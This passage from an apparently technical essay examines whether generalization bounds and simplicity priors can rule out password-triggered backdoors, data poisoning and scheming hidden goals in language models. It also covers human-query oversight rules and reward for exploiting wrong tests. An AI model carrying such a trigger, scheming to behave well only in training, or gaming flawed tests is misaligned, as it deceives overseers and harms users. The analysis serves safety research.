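For the 70B model with a perfect record on 1.2 trillion tokens, treated as independent, the second quantity is 8.1 percent divided by ρ(ε), which reaches 100 percent when ρ(ε) falls to 0.081. The guarantee therefore disappears once some sufficiently common kind of input is about 12 times as frequent in deployment as in training.

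A password's frequency can change far more than that. Suppose the password affects one position in 10¹² of the training text, which is about one occurrence in the whole corpus, and one position in ten in deployment. For any ε up to 0.1, the affected positions are one of the sets E, so ρ(ε) is at most 10⁻¹² / 0.1 = 10⁻¹¹. The sample must then be at least 10¹¹ times as large as without the shift, so certifying a harm rate of 10 percent for the 70B model would take at least 9.7 × 10²² tokens instead of 9.7 × 10¹¹.

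If the password never occurs in training, ρ(ε) is zero for every ε up to the deployment trigger rate q, so no sample is large enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most cases of practical interest are like this, because deployment includes inputs that never occurred in training.

### A limit on the trigger rate

The theorem can still be informative when ε is above q. Suppose the password affects 10 percent of positions in deployment and none in training, and the other 90 percent follow the training distribution. If a set has a deployment probability of 20 percent, at least half of that probability comes from unaffected positions. Those positions have a training probability of at least 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percent. So ρ(0.2) is about 0.56, and the bound limits the harm rate in deployment to 20 percent.

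A direct calculation gives a slightly tighter bound of about 17.3 percent (0.9 × 8.1 + 10), because the harm rate is at most 8.1 percent on the 90 percent of positions that are ordinary and at most 100 percent on the other 10 percent.

Generalization bounds can therefore still be useful when the distribution shifts. An Occam bound guarantees nothing about deployment without an assumption that links the training and deployment distributions, but a simple assumption can be enough to obtain a limit. In this example, the assumption is that the password affects at most 10 percent of positions. No amount of training data can confirm this, because it depends on how users and attackers behave. Even within the resulting limit, the backdoor can work every time someone uses the password.

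### Measuring how far two distributions can pull models apart

A developer who doesn't know what the trigger is might compare training and deployment inputs more generally. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider problems such as using a spam filter trained on one group's email for a new user. For every model h in a class, they prove that

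deployment error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + D + λ

Two models in the class may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other. D is the largest difference between the training and deployment disagreement rates across all pairs of models. λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the training and deployment distributions that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most D higher than in training. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. For a spam filter with a 1 percent error rate in training, a D of 5 percentage points and a λ of 2 percentage points, the error rate for the new user is at most 8 percent.

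The developer can estimate D without labeling the deployment inputs, by training a classifier to tell them from training inputs. The classifier's success indicates how large D is. This is practical for small classes of models, but the class of all models that 140 billion bits can encode may have a VC dimension as high as 1.4 × 10¹¹. For that value, reducing the theorem's allowance for sampling error to 10 percentage points would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ inputs from each source, or 14,000 times the number of tokens in the corpus.

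The clean and backdoored assistants disagree only on inputs with the trigger, so if both are in the class, D is at least q − p. The bound therefore correctly allows for the backdoor. But D is also at least as large as the change in frequency of any other trigger that some model in the class could use. If all the training text dates from before 2030 and all the deployment text is later, D can be 100 percentage points for a class that includes models with a date trigger. The bound is then vacuous for every model in the class, including the clean one.

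Aaronson and colleagues make this criticism using the red pixel example. The plain rule and the XOR rule agree throughout training but always disagree once the pixel is yellow, so D takes its largest possible value, even though a classifier that ignores the pixel would work perfectly. They consider the requirement that D be small too strict to be met in almost any case of practical interest. The bound is this pessimistic because it covers every model in the class, including the XOR rule, which does fail. A tighter bound has to take into account which inputs the trained model uses.

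### When the right answers stay the same

Another common assumption is covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs may change but the correct answer to each input stays the same. This seems reasonable for the coding assistant, since insecure code is a wrong answer whether or not the request contains a password.

A small D and a small λ together are sufficient for learning to carry over to deployment. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if either is not small, assuming covariate shift doesn't make up for it. This holds for every learning algorithm that has labeled examples only from the training distribution, even if it also has unlabeled inputs from deployment.

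One of the paper's examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. Each model answers 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Two such models disagree only between their cutoffs, and any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so D is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions. But a model that fits the training data answers 0 on every training point, so it is wrong on almost every deployment point.

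The general proof resembles Srivastava's argument about testers who see only a model's outputs. It uses two possible sets of correct answers that agree on every training input and differ on every deployment input. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever model it produces, the model's error rates on deployment inputs under the two sets add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

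The coding assistant meets two of the three conditions. The correct answers don't change, and λ is small because the clean model does well on both distributions. But D is not small, and by these theorems no algorithm can make up for that in every case.

Reweighting, a popular remedy, gives more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. The same paper describes two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabeled deployment inputs. Reweighting reduces the error rate from about 100 percent to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100 percent in the other. The password makes reweighting even less reliable. If it affects one training position in 10¹² and one deployment position in ten, each affected training position must count 10¹¹ times as much as usual, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a single occurrence. If the password never occurs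 in training, there are no affected positions to reweight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general principle that making two sets of inputs look alike can't supply answers where the training data contain no information.

### Requiring a match only on the features in use

The main theorem of Aaronson and colleagues does take account of what the trained model uses. They describe each input as a list of n features, such as the pixels of an image, and call a model k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of them. The true rule must also be k-sparse. The number of training examples required is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

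m ≈ (d + k log n) / ε

where d is now the VC dimension of models that use k given features. The term k log n is the price of searching for the right features. For 10 pixels out of a million, it is about 138.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse model that fits this sample perfectly has an error rate of at most ε in deployment, provided that the features that the model or the true rule uses (at most 2k in total) have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way.

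This follows because only those features determine whether the model agrees with the true rule on an input. If they have the same distribution in training and deployment, the model is wrong equally often in both, and the ordinary theorem limits how often it is wrong in training.

Unlike the bound with D, the theorem distinguishes between the two cat-and-dog rules. When the top-left pixel turns yellow, the guarantee still holds for a classifier that ignores the pixel, but the XOR rule gets no guarantee because it uses the pixel, whose distribution has changed. Requiring a match only on the features that the true rule uses would not be enough, because the XOR rule would meet that requirement and still be wrong on every image.

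Sparsity also offers an answer to Goodman. If the features of a gemstone are its type and the date, "green" depends only on the type, while "grue" depends on both. But this answer depends on which features come with the data. If an image classifier received "x XOR y" and "y" as features, the XOR rule would use one of them and the plain rule would need both. Aaronson and colleagues accept some dependence on the given features, arguing that experience always arrives through distinguished features such as sight and hearing. They also prove a version in which models depend on a few weighted combinations of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. That version doesn't protect against the XOR recoding, which is not a rotation.

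Their experiment with US census data shows how much unnecessary features can matter. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many of them each model used. They measured accuracy separately for each of the two income groups and averaged the results.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
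|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 percent | 81.7 percent |
| 102 | 87.5 percent | 86.8 percent |
| 311 | 87.7 percent | 86.5 percent |
| 604 | 87.7 percent | 85.4 percent |
| 702 | 87.6 percent | 77.3 percent |

The models with 102 and 702 columns are almost equally accurate in California, but their accuracy differs by 9.5 percentage points in Texas. A held-out test in California would not have revealed that gap. The result fits the theory but doesn't test the theorem's condition, because the researchers compared the two states one column at a time and couldn't know which columns the true rule uses.

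### The password as a feature

The sparsity theorem allows deployment inputs to differ from training inputs in everything except the features the model uses, and a backdoor's trigger is by definition one of those features. The theorem therefore covers the backdoored coding assistant only if the password is as common in deployment as in training. A version for approximate matches allows a weight ratio below 1 on the relevant features, but the required sample grows in inverse proportion to that ratio. If the password goes from one position in 10¹² in training to one in ten in deployment, the required sample grows by a factor of at least 10¹¹, just as before.

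Checking the condition is also difficult, because the developer has to know which features of the input the model uses. Comparing features one at a time isn't enough, since each of the password's ten tokens could be equally common in training and deployment even though the full sequence occurs only in deployment.

Language models also aren't sparse in their tokens. A model that looks for a password anywhere in a request depends on every token. So does the clean assistant, which has to read the whole request to write the program. If tokens are the features, the condition requires entire requests to have the same distribution in training and deployment, which is the assumption the theorem was meant to relax. An analyst could instead describe requests by more abstract features, such as the programming language, and try to show that the assistant depends on only a few of them. For a backdoored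 assistant, a complete list of those features would have to include whether the password is present, so the analyst would need to find the trigger before the theorem could help.

### Other ways to link training and deployment

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's error on complex new tasks by the sum of its error rates on the individual steps, measured on the training distribution. This bound helps when a new task combines familiar steps, but it doesn't cover how a model reacts to a password that never occurred in training.

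*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into a part that developers can observe and a part they can't, and points out that the usual corrections handle only the observable part. Its method assumes a strength for the unobserved variables and calculates a limit on how badly a language model could perform. To apply it to a backdoor triggered by a secret password, a developer would have to guess the strength of an influence that has never appeared in the data.

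Labeled examples from deployment remove most of the guesswork about how a model will perform there. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends a compression bound for language models to a second distribution for which labeled data are available. If the choice of model didn't depend on those data, the bound no longer needs a penalty for description length and reduces to an ordinary held-out test.

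Such a test can require very few requests. If the password appears in one deployment request in ten, 30 randomly chosen requests have a 96 percent chance of including it, so a tester who can recognize insecure code would probably discover the backdoor. Without deployment data, the weight-ratio theorem required more than 10²² tokens. But the test covers only the source of those 30 requests. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and deployment, and an attacker can cause such a change by waiting until after the test to use the password.

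## Do bounds that drop the same-distribution assumption close the gap?

Some error bounds need no assumption about how training and deployment inputs are related. They come from the theory of sequence prediction, in which a learner predicts symbols one at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. The symbols don't have to be independent, and their source can change at any point, so the proof still holds if an attacker waits until after training to use a password. If a bound based on description length can rule out a backdoor, it should be one of these.

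### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff described the basic method in 1964. Solomonoff induction starts with every program that could generate the sequence and weights them by a simplicity prior, so program h gets a weight of 2^(−L(h)). It predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each symbol, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the symbol, which eliminates any program that gave it zero probability, and then rescales the weights.

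Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a short proof for a sequence that some program μ generates without randomness. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the probabilities that the weighted average gives to the correct symbol at each step. Then for any number of steps n,

(1 − z₁) + (1 − z₂) + … + (1 − zₙ) ≤ L(μ) ln 2

Since 1 − z is never more than −ln z, the sum on the left is at most −ln(z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ). This product is the probability the method initially assigned to the whole sequence. Program μ gives the sequence a probability of 1 and has an initial weight of 2^(−L(μ)), so the product is at least 2^(−L(μ)), and the bound follows.

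For a process with a 100-bit description, the probabilities given to wrong symbols add up to at most 69.3, however long the sequence is. The correct symbol can get a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each time this happens, the product of the correct symbols' probabilities falls by at least half, and that product can't fall below 2^-100.

For random processes, Hutter states the same limit on the expected total of a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a version that assumes no true process. On every sequence, the weighted average's total loss in bits exceeds that of any program in the mixture by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the program's starting weight.

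The cat-and-dog classifier shows why this is an advance. Suppose the plain rule and the XOR rule have equal weights after training on images with a red pixel. The learner may misclassify the first image with a yellow pixel, but once it sees the right answer, the XOR rule's weight falls to zero. Any grue-like rule loses all its weight at its first counterexample, even if the code makes such rules shorter than plain ones.

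No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Sterkenburg explains this with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Every practical approximation therefore loses the guarantee that covers every computable sequence, and keeps only a guarantee relative to the programs it includes.

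### A version for neural networks

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives such a comparison for networks. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all settings of the weights within a box. For each input, it predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging the predictions of all settings, then sees the label and updates by Bayes' rule. The inputs can come from anywhere. For every number of inputs N, every setting w* in the box and every tolerance ε ≥ 0,

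learner's total expected loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total expected loss of w*

All losses are in bits. C(w*, ε) is log₂ of the ratio of the whole box's volume to the volume of the settings that match w*. A setting matches w* only if the log-probabilities it gives to the labels are within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. The proof discards all other settings from the average, which can only raise the loss.

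If a millionth of the box has a loss within 0.01 bits per input of w*'s, C is about 20 bits. Over 10,000 inputs, the learner's total loss is then at most 20 + 100 = 120 bits more than w*'s, or 0.012 bits per input.

The requirement to match on every input replaces the assumption of independent draws. Singular learning theory, an older account of Bayesian learning in networks, uses a similar volume but requires a match only on average over the training distribution. A backdoored network with a rare trigger can match the clean network on average, but it fails Bushnaq's requirement to match on every input.

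Real training only partly meets these conditions. Gradient descent ends with one setting of the weights instead of averaging over all of them. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Bushnaq only tentatively suggests that fitting a network by gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction. The bound is useful only if some w* also predicts well on the deployment inputs. It is an open question how large C is for real networks and whether a uniform prior over weights resembles a simplicity prior over programs. Bushnaq doubts that this resemblance holds for every architecture and could not prove it for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, even when they write out their reasoning.

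The 70B model at 2 bits per weight has 2^(140 billion) possible settings, so a single setting has a share of 2^(−140 billion), and C is at most 140 billion bits even with ε = 0. The proof works the same way for tokens as for yes-or-no labels. An ideal learner that averaged over all these settings would therefore lose at most 0.117 bits per token more than the clean model over any 1.2 trillion tokens, whatever their source.

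### Errors that the total allows

The bound limits the learner's total loss beyond the clean model's, and a small part of that excess is enough for a backdoor. If each insecure program adds one bit to the excess, the bound allows 140 billion insecure programs, and they could all come after training. Hutter points out that after a fixed number of observations, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

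The limit on future errors is tighter if the training data have already supplied most of the information needed to predict correctly. Hutter considers a learner that keeps seeing the same picture, whose description takes a million bits. The bound on total errors allows hundreds of thousands, but once the learner has seen the picture, the limit on further errors is a small constant. Similarly, if the coding assistant's clean model has a weight of 2^(−100) after training, Sterkenburg's inequality limits the learner's additional loss from then on to 100 bits, which is at most 100 insecure programs at one bit each.

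The limit applies to the number of errors, regardless of how much harm each one does, so the first error could be the worst. A hundred errors over a lifetime would be an excellent record for spam filtering, but an attacker who controls when the password appears can wait until an error would do the most harm.

The limit also depends on corrections. After the first insecure program, the learner must find out that the right answer was a secure one, so that it gives less weight to the backdoored hypotheses. Developers often deploy a model with frozen weights, so corrections no longer change it. If the password appears in one request in ten, a frozen assistant with the backdoor writes 100,000 insecure programs in a million requests, and the bound does not rule this out.

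A language model with frozen weights can still learn from the text in its context. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports that large trained networks predicted optimally on sequences from one family of random sources, a task that requires averaging over many hypotheses. A user's correction might therefore change the assistant's behavior for the rest of a conversation. However, the next conversation starts without that correction, and a backdoored model might not respond to it at all.

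### The cost of a switch at step N

A hypothesis can also avoid correction by agreeing with the clean model for as long as anyone checks. Take the hypothesis "as before until step N, then otherwise". Apart from a constant and the description of the new behavior, it costs only the bits needed to write down N. Hutter gives the standard limit

L(N) ≤ log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂ N + constant

For N = 10¹², the first term is 39.9 and the second is 10.6, so the total is about 50 bits. The switching hypothesis therefore starts with about 2^(−50) times the weight of the plain one. Up to step N, the two hypotheses agree on the probability of every symbol, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors and the ratio between them does not change.

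A switch at any particular step has a tiny weight, but the switch could happen at infinitely many later steps. Summing 2^(−L(n)) over all n greater than N, with the formula above as the code length L(n), gives a total weight of about 0.69 / log₂ N.

| Steps of agreement so far | Bits to write down N | Weight of a switch at step N | Weight of all later switches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 percent |
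| 1 million | 29 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 percent |
| 1 trillion | 50 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 percent |

The weights are relative to that of the hypothesis that never switches, and they leave out the constant and the bits needed to describe the new behavior. The data eliminate hypotheses that switch early, but a billion times as much data lowers the combined weight of those that switch later by only a factor of four.

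Simple numbers have shorter descriptions than the formula suggests. Hutter notes that Solomonoff induction therefore gives a higher probability to a break in the pattern at step 2²⁰ than at a comparable random step. He mentions the software problems that people expected on January 1, 2000 as a case where a simple date mattered.

A password can replace the step number. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that every model in such a mixture has a twin that behaves identically until some event occurs for the first time, then follows a different policy. The twin's extra length depends on the descriptions of the event and the new policy, but not on the amount of training data. With the 200 bits counted earlier for the password and the security hole, the twin's weight stays at 2^(−200) times the clean model's until someone uses the password.

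Such a small weight is harmless by itself in an average dominated by the clean model, but it becomes dangerous when another process, such as reinforcement learning, searches for it. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive model. Cohen and colleagues show that when the predictive model is a Bayesian mixture, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward after a simple new event and incur only a small penalty, even if the people the mixture imitates would never act that way. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B as the predictive model, reinforcement learning exploited the probability that the model assigned to simple behaviors. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

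### Asking before acting

A learner could also avoid the first error if it asked for the right answer before acting. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that does this while imitating a human. It keeps a weighted collection of models of the human and selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any selected model gives it. When the selected models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the human to choose.

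Suppose the learner writes programs, and both the clean and the backdoored model are in the serious set. When a request contains the password, the clean model gives almost no probability to the insecure program, and the backdoored model gives almost none to the secure one. The learner therefore asks the human, who writes a secure program, and the backdoored model loses nearly all its weight without having done any harm. This holds however rare the password is, even if it never appeared in earlier data.

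The proofs require the true model of the human to be in the collection. If its starting weight is w, it stays in the serious set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The number of questions is limited too. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

The questions may never stop entirely, but they must become rarer.

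In a toy test, the learner recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, using 531,441 possible models of a human agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. It asked about 490 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all models start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the proven bound is too loose to be useful even here. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suspect that better bounds are possible. The current limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w once α is small enough to keep the true model in the set. For a model with a weight of 2^(−140 billion), 1/w alone has 42 billion digits.

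### Is it enough for the correct model to be in the collection?

Most of the debate over this proposal took place under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online post that announced it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano constructed a hard case in which a learner faces N decisions and has N hypotheses about the human, only one of them correct. At each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At one decision, the one that disagrees is the correct hypothesis, and all the wrong ones predict the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to ask the human at all N. If the hypotheses have equal weights, N is 1/w.

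The full weighted average would rarely err here, because the majority is right at nearly every decision. In general, its errors grow with the logarithm of 1/w, while the errors of a learner that follows only the heaviest hypothesis can grow with 1/w. For w = 2^(−20), that is about 20 errors compared with a million. But even one error can be catastrophic, and the majority can make such an error when no other hypothesis agrees with the correct one. A majority vote is safe only if most of the weight belongs to harmless hypotheses, and the asking rule is meant for cases where that is in doubt.

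Michael Cohen, who proposed the method, replied that Christiano's case is unrealistic at the start of learning. Most wrong models would fail to predict even one paragraph of real data, so the correct model's weight would grow exponentially at first. Only models that can predict well would remain, and some of these might make errors deliberately. From then on, the number of questions would depend on the weight of these deceptive models relative to the correct one.

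Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule for which this comparison is explicit. Assume that the correct hypothesis has a weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. For a yes-or-no decision, the learner acts if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if they all agree. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. When the remaining weight is close to ε, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is therefore roughly

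number of questions ≈ log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 2^(−40) and δ = 2^(−50), the second term is 1,024. Christiano accepted the analysis for a human who always gives the same answer, but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He wrote that for models with a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one. The learner would then need about 10³⁰ questions, too many for the method to be usable, even though a 100-bit difference hardly affects the Occam bound for the 70B model.

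Cohen instead expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to compute both the right answer and when to betray. The part that computes the answer should be a shorter model on its own. Christiano objected that a part can take more bits to describe than the whole, for example when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. He added that if Cohen's argument held, the asking rule would be unnecessary, because the simplest model would already be safe.

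In the proposal, Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can still select a treacherous model. Another commenter objected that the proposal avoids the problem by assuming the trained model is a perfect Bayesian, but later withdrew the objection. A practical gap remains because gradient descent does not keep a collection of rival models to compare. Christiano expected efficient training to resemble a search for the single best hypothesis, in which case running all the plausible rivals could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ.

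The safety theorem therefore holds if the correct model is included and α is suitable, but this doesn't guarantee a practical number of questions, because that number depends on the correct model's weight. It is also doubtful that the correct model is included, since Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computational model of a human will always differ somewhat from the human. They leave approximate models to later work. Kosoy's rule also assumes that stopping to ask is never dangerous, which might be false if many systems stopped at once.

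Some researchers consider plain imitation safe enough without such a rule. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one that training might produce a deceptive model. Its conclusion is about extinction, which is a much more severe harm than a security hole in a program.

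## Does a preference for simple models make hidden goals unlikely?

The number of questions in Kosoy's rule depends on how much weight treacherous models have compared with the correct one, and 200 bits can be decisive in that comparison.

The Occam bound divides the backdoor's 200 bits by the number of tokens, but Bayes' rule does not divide them by anything. If the weights of the clean and the backdoored assistant come from a simplicity prior, then after training

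odds of backdoored to clean = 2^(−extra bits) × (probability of the data under the backdoored model / probability under the clean model)

The two descriptions share 140 billion bits, which cancel out. If the password never occurs in training, the odds stay at 2^(−200), like those of the twin models that Cohen and colleagues describe.

| Extra bits | Rise in the 70B model's complexity term | Odds under a simplicity prior, if both models fit equally well |
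|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 1 to 1,000 |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 to 10¹⁵ |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 to 10⁶⁰ |
| 1 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 to 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ |

The bound holds for whichever model training selects, so it can't be used to predict which model that will be. Its failure to rule out a backdoor is therefore not evidence that training produces one. A simplicity prior, however, can describe which models training tends to select. If it does so accurately, a trigger that adds bits without improving the fit makes a model much less likely to be selected.

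According to one hopeful argument, hidden goals should almost never appear, because training prefers simple models and a hidden goal is an unnecessary complication. A hidden goal is one that a model pursues only when it judges the circumstances right, behaving as wanted until then. Researchers call a model with such a goal a schemer if it behaves well in training to gain power later.

### Adding up the triggers

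The odds of 2^(−200) are for one particular password. A developer worried about accidental backdoors would worry equally about any of the roughly 2¹⁵⁰ possible passwords. Together, the backdoored models have a weight of 2¹⁵⁰ × 2^(−200) = 2^(−50), or about one in 10¹⁵. The bits that specify the password cancel out, leaving 40 bits for the hidden behavior and 10 to mark the exception.

The hidden behavior can vary too. If one in 1,000 of the 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit instructions is harmful, the harmful backdoors have a total weight of about 2^(−20), or one in a million. The 10 bits for marking an exception also depend on the choice of code. If a single bit marks whether a description has an exception, models with exceptions can have as much total weight as models without them.

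However, most of this weight belongs to passwords that nobody will type. An accidental backdoor does harm only if its trigger occurs in deployment. Suppose a million conditions, such as a later date or a new kind of task, are absent from training but likely in deployment, and each takes 40 bits to describe. Summing over them recovers only 20 of the 40 bits, so the weight of harmful backdoors falls from one in a million to about one in a trillion.

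Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, applies the same kind of sum to hidden goals. Suppose the designers' intended goal takes a bits to describe. Describing a hidden goal takes l bits to specify that it is some long-term goal, and b more to specify which one. Each hidden goal has a weight of 2^(−(l + b)), but there are 2^b of them, so their total weight is 2^(−l). With a = 50, l = 30 and b = 40, each hidden goal is about a million times less likely than the intended goal, but together they are about a million times more likely.

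The cancellation works only if nearly every choice of the b bits gives a model that does well in training. This is true of passwords that never occur in the training data. For hidden goals, the cancellation requires that almost any long-term aim would give the model a reason to behave well. Hubinger accepts that others may dispute the assumption that l is smaller than a.

### Whether such counts mean anything

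Hubinger made this argument in reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which rejects the inference from "there are more schemers" to "training probably produces a schemer". Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, almost all functions that get the 992 problems right give wrong answers to the rest, but trained networks still learn to add.

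Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to behave this way. The classifiers were almost perfect on the training images and no better than chance on new ones, and their weights were close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training instead produced classifiers with 98.5 percent accuracy on new images.

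Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but argues for counting programs instead, weighted by a simplicity prior. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, its prior probability is about 2^13,000 times that of all the memorizing programs combined, even though those programs can do anything on the remaining problems. A model with a hidden goal does not need to store the answers, because it can also get them from a short general rule.

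This reply saves the counting argument only if neural networks resemble random programs. Belrose answered that we have no reason to expect reasoning about random programs to apply to networks, and that the weighting strongly favors short programs, so it is not neutral. Hubinger called the weighting a reasonable first approximation, given that networks don't generally overfit. If Belrose is right, the hopeful argument also loses its support, since it uses the same kind of prior.

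Carlsmith had not endorsed the strict version of the counting argument and takes a weaker version more seriously. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a well-performing model to be a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone finds a reason to think training avoids it. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be odd to be confident that he avoided Chinese food, and learning that he prefers golf to the city's many cinemas would do little to justify that confidence.

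The success of ordinary training would be evidence against scheming if the bias that prevents overfitting also worked against hidden goals. The usual candidate for that bias is a preference for simplicity, so the argument depends on whether a model with hidden goals is simpler than one without them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, partly because they think other known biases of networks make it less likely.

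### When the data pay for the extra bits

The odds of 2^(−200) also assume that both models fit the training data equally well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe an ideal learner that chooses the model with the lowest value of

description length + N × (average excess loss in bits)

where N is the number of training examples and the excess is measured against the true probabilities. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. A longer model wins once its better predictions have saved more bits than its description adds.

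Suppose k training examples contain the password and are followed by insecure code, and the backdoored model predicts each of them s bits better than the clean one. The odds of the backdoored model against the clean one are then 2^(ks − 200). At one bit per example, 200 examples make the models equally likely, and 300 make the backdoored one 2¹⁰⁰ times more likely. Those 300 examples lower the average loss over 1.2 trillion tokens by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token, so the bound cannot be used to detect them any more than it can the trigger itself. If each example is a 50-token program that the backdoored model predicts 2 bits per token better, two examples make the models equally likely.

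The calculation depends on the number of examples, not their share of the data. This fits with what Souly and colleagues found, that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents works at every model size. But real training was less sensitive than an ideal learner would be. Their backdoor failed with 100 documents, even though a saving of 10 bits per document would have totaled 1,000 bits.

The examples need not come from an attacker. Marty and colleagues tested networks on judging whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a color and a small watermark in its last column of pixels. Both helped predict the label, but how they did so depended on where the image came from. Color was a simple shortcut, while using the watermarks required learning many arbitrary patterns, so the theory predicts that a learner will ignore the watermarks until it has enough data. If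 the watermark rule were 5,000 bits longer and saved 0.05 bits per image, an ideal learner would adopt it after 100,000 images. The networks switched between types of rule in the order the theory predicts, so more data first made them more reliable under distribution shift but could later make them less reliable.

Reinforcement learning can reward conditional behavior in a similar way. If some of the tests that grade a coding assistant are wrong, an assistant that always follows the user's instructions loses reward on those tasks. One that follows instructions except when a test is wrong gets full reward, so training may favor it even though its rule is longer.

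Data can also provide evidence against a trigger. If 200 examples contained the password followed by secure code, the backdoored model would be at an even greater disadvantage.

### A hidden goal might be the shorter description

The 200-bit calculation starts with a clean model and adds an exception, but a model with a hidden goal might work differently. Suppose the model has a simple long-term goal and can predict that developers will change or discard it if it misbehaves. It can then infer that it should behave well in training. It needs no separately specified trigger, because the switch from good behavior to bad follows from the goal and the model's information about its situation.

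Carlsmith discusses Hubinger's version of this argument, in which a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions and a goal. The candidate models share the first two parts, so only their goals differ in length. An aligned model must have the goal its designers intended, which may be complicated. A schemer, which behaves well in training as a means to some other goal, can have the shortest of the many goals that give it a reason to do so. If that goal were 100 bits shorter than the intended one, a simplicity prior would favor the schemer by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

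Carlsmith thinks schemers probably have somewhat simpler goals, but that the advantage is very small. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 percent of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights. Even this overstates the difference, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. The only difference is in how many bits it takes to specify one concept rather than another as the goal, which is at most 50 in Carlsmith's earlier calculation with 2⁵⁰ concepts.

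Whether a schemer's 50-bit advantage in simplicity is small depends on how training selects models. Carlsmith measures it as a share of a large model's capacity, and by that measure it is negligible. Under a strict simplicity prior, it favors the schemer by odds of 10¹⁵ to 1. If differences this small are too small to affect which model training selects, we can't rely on a preference for simplicity to rule out a 200-bit trigger either.

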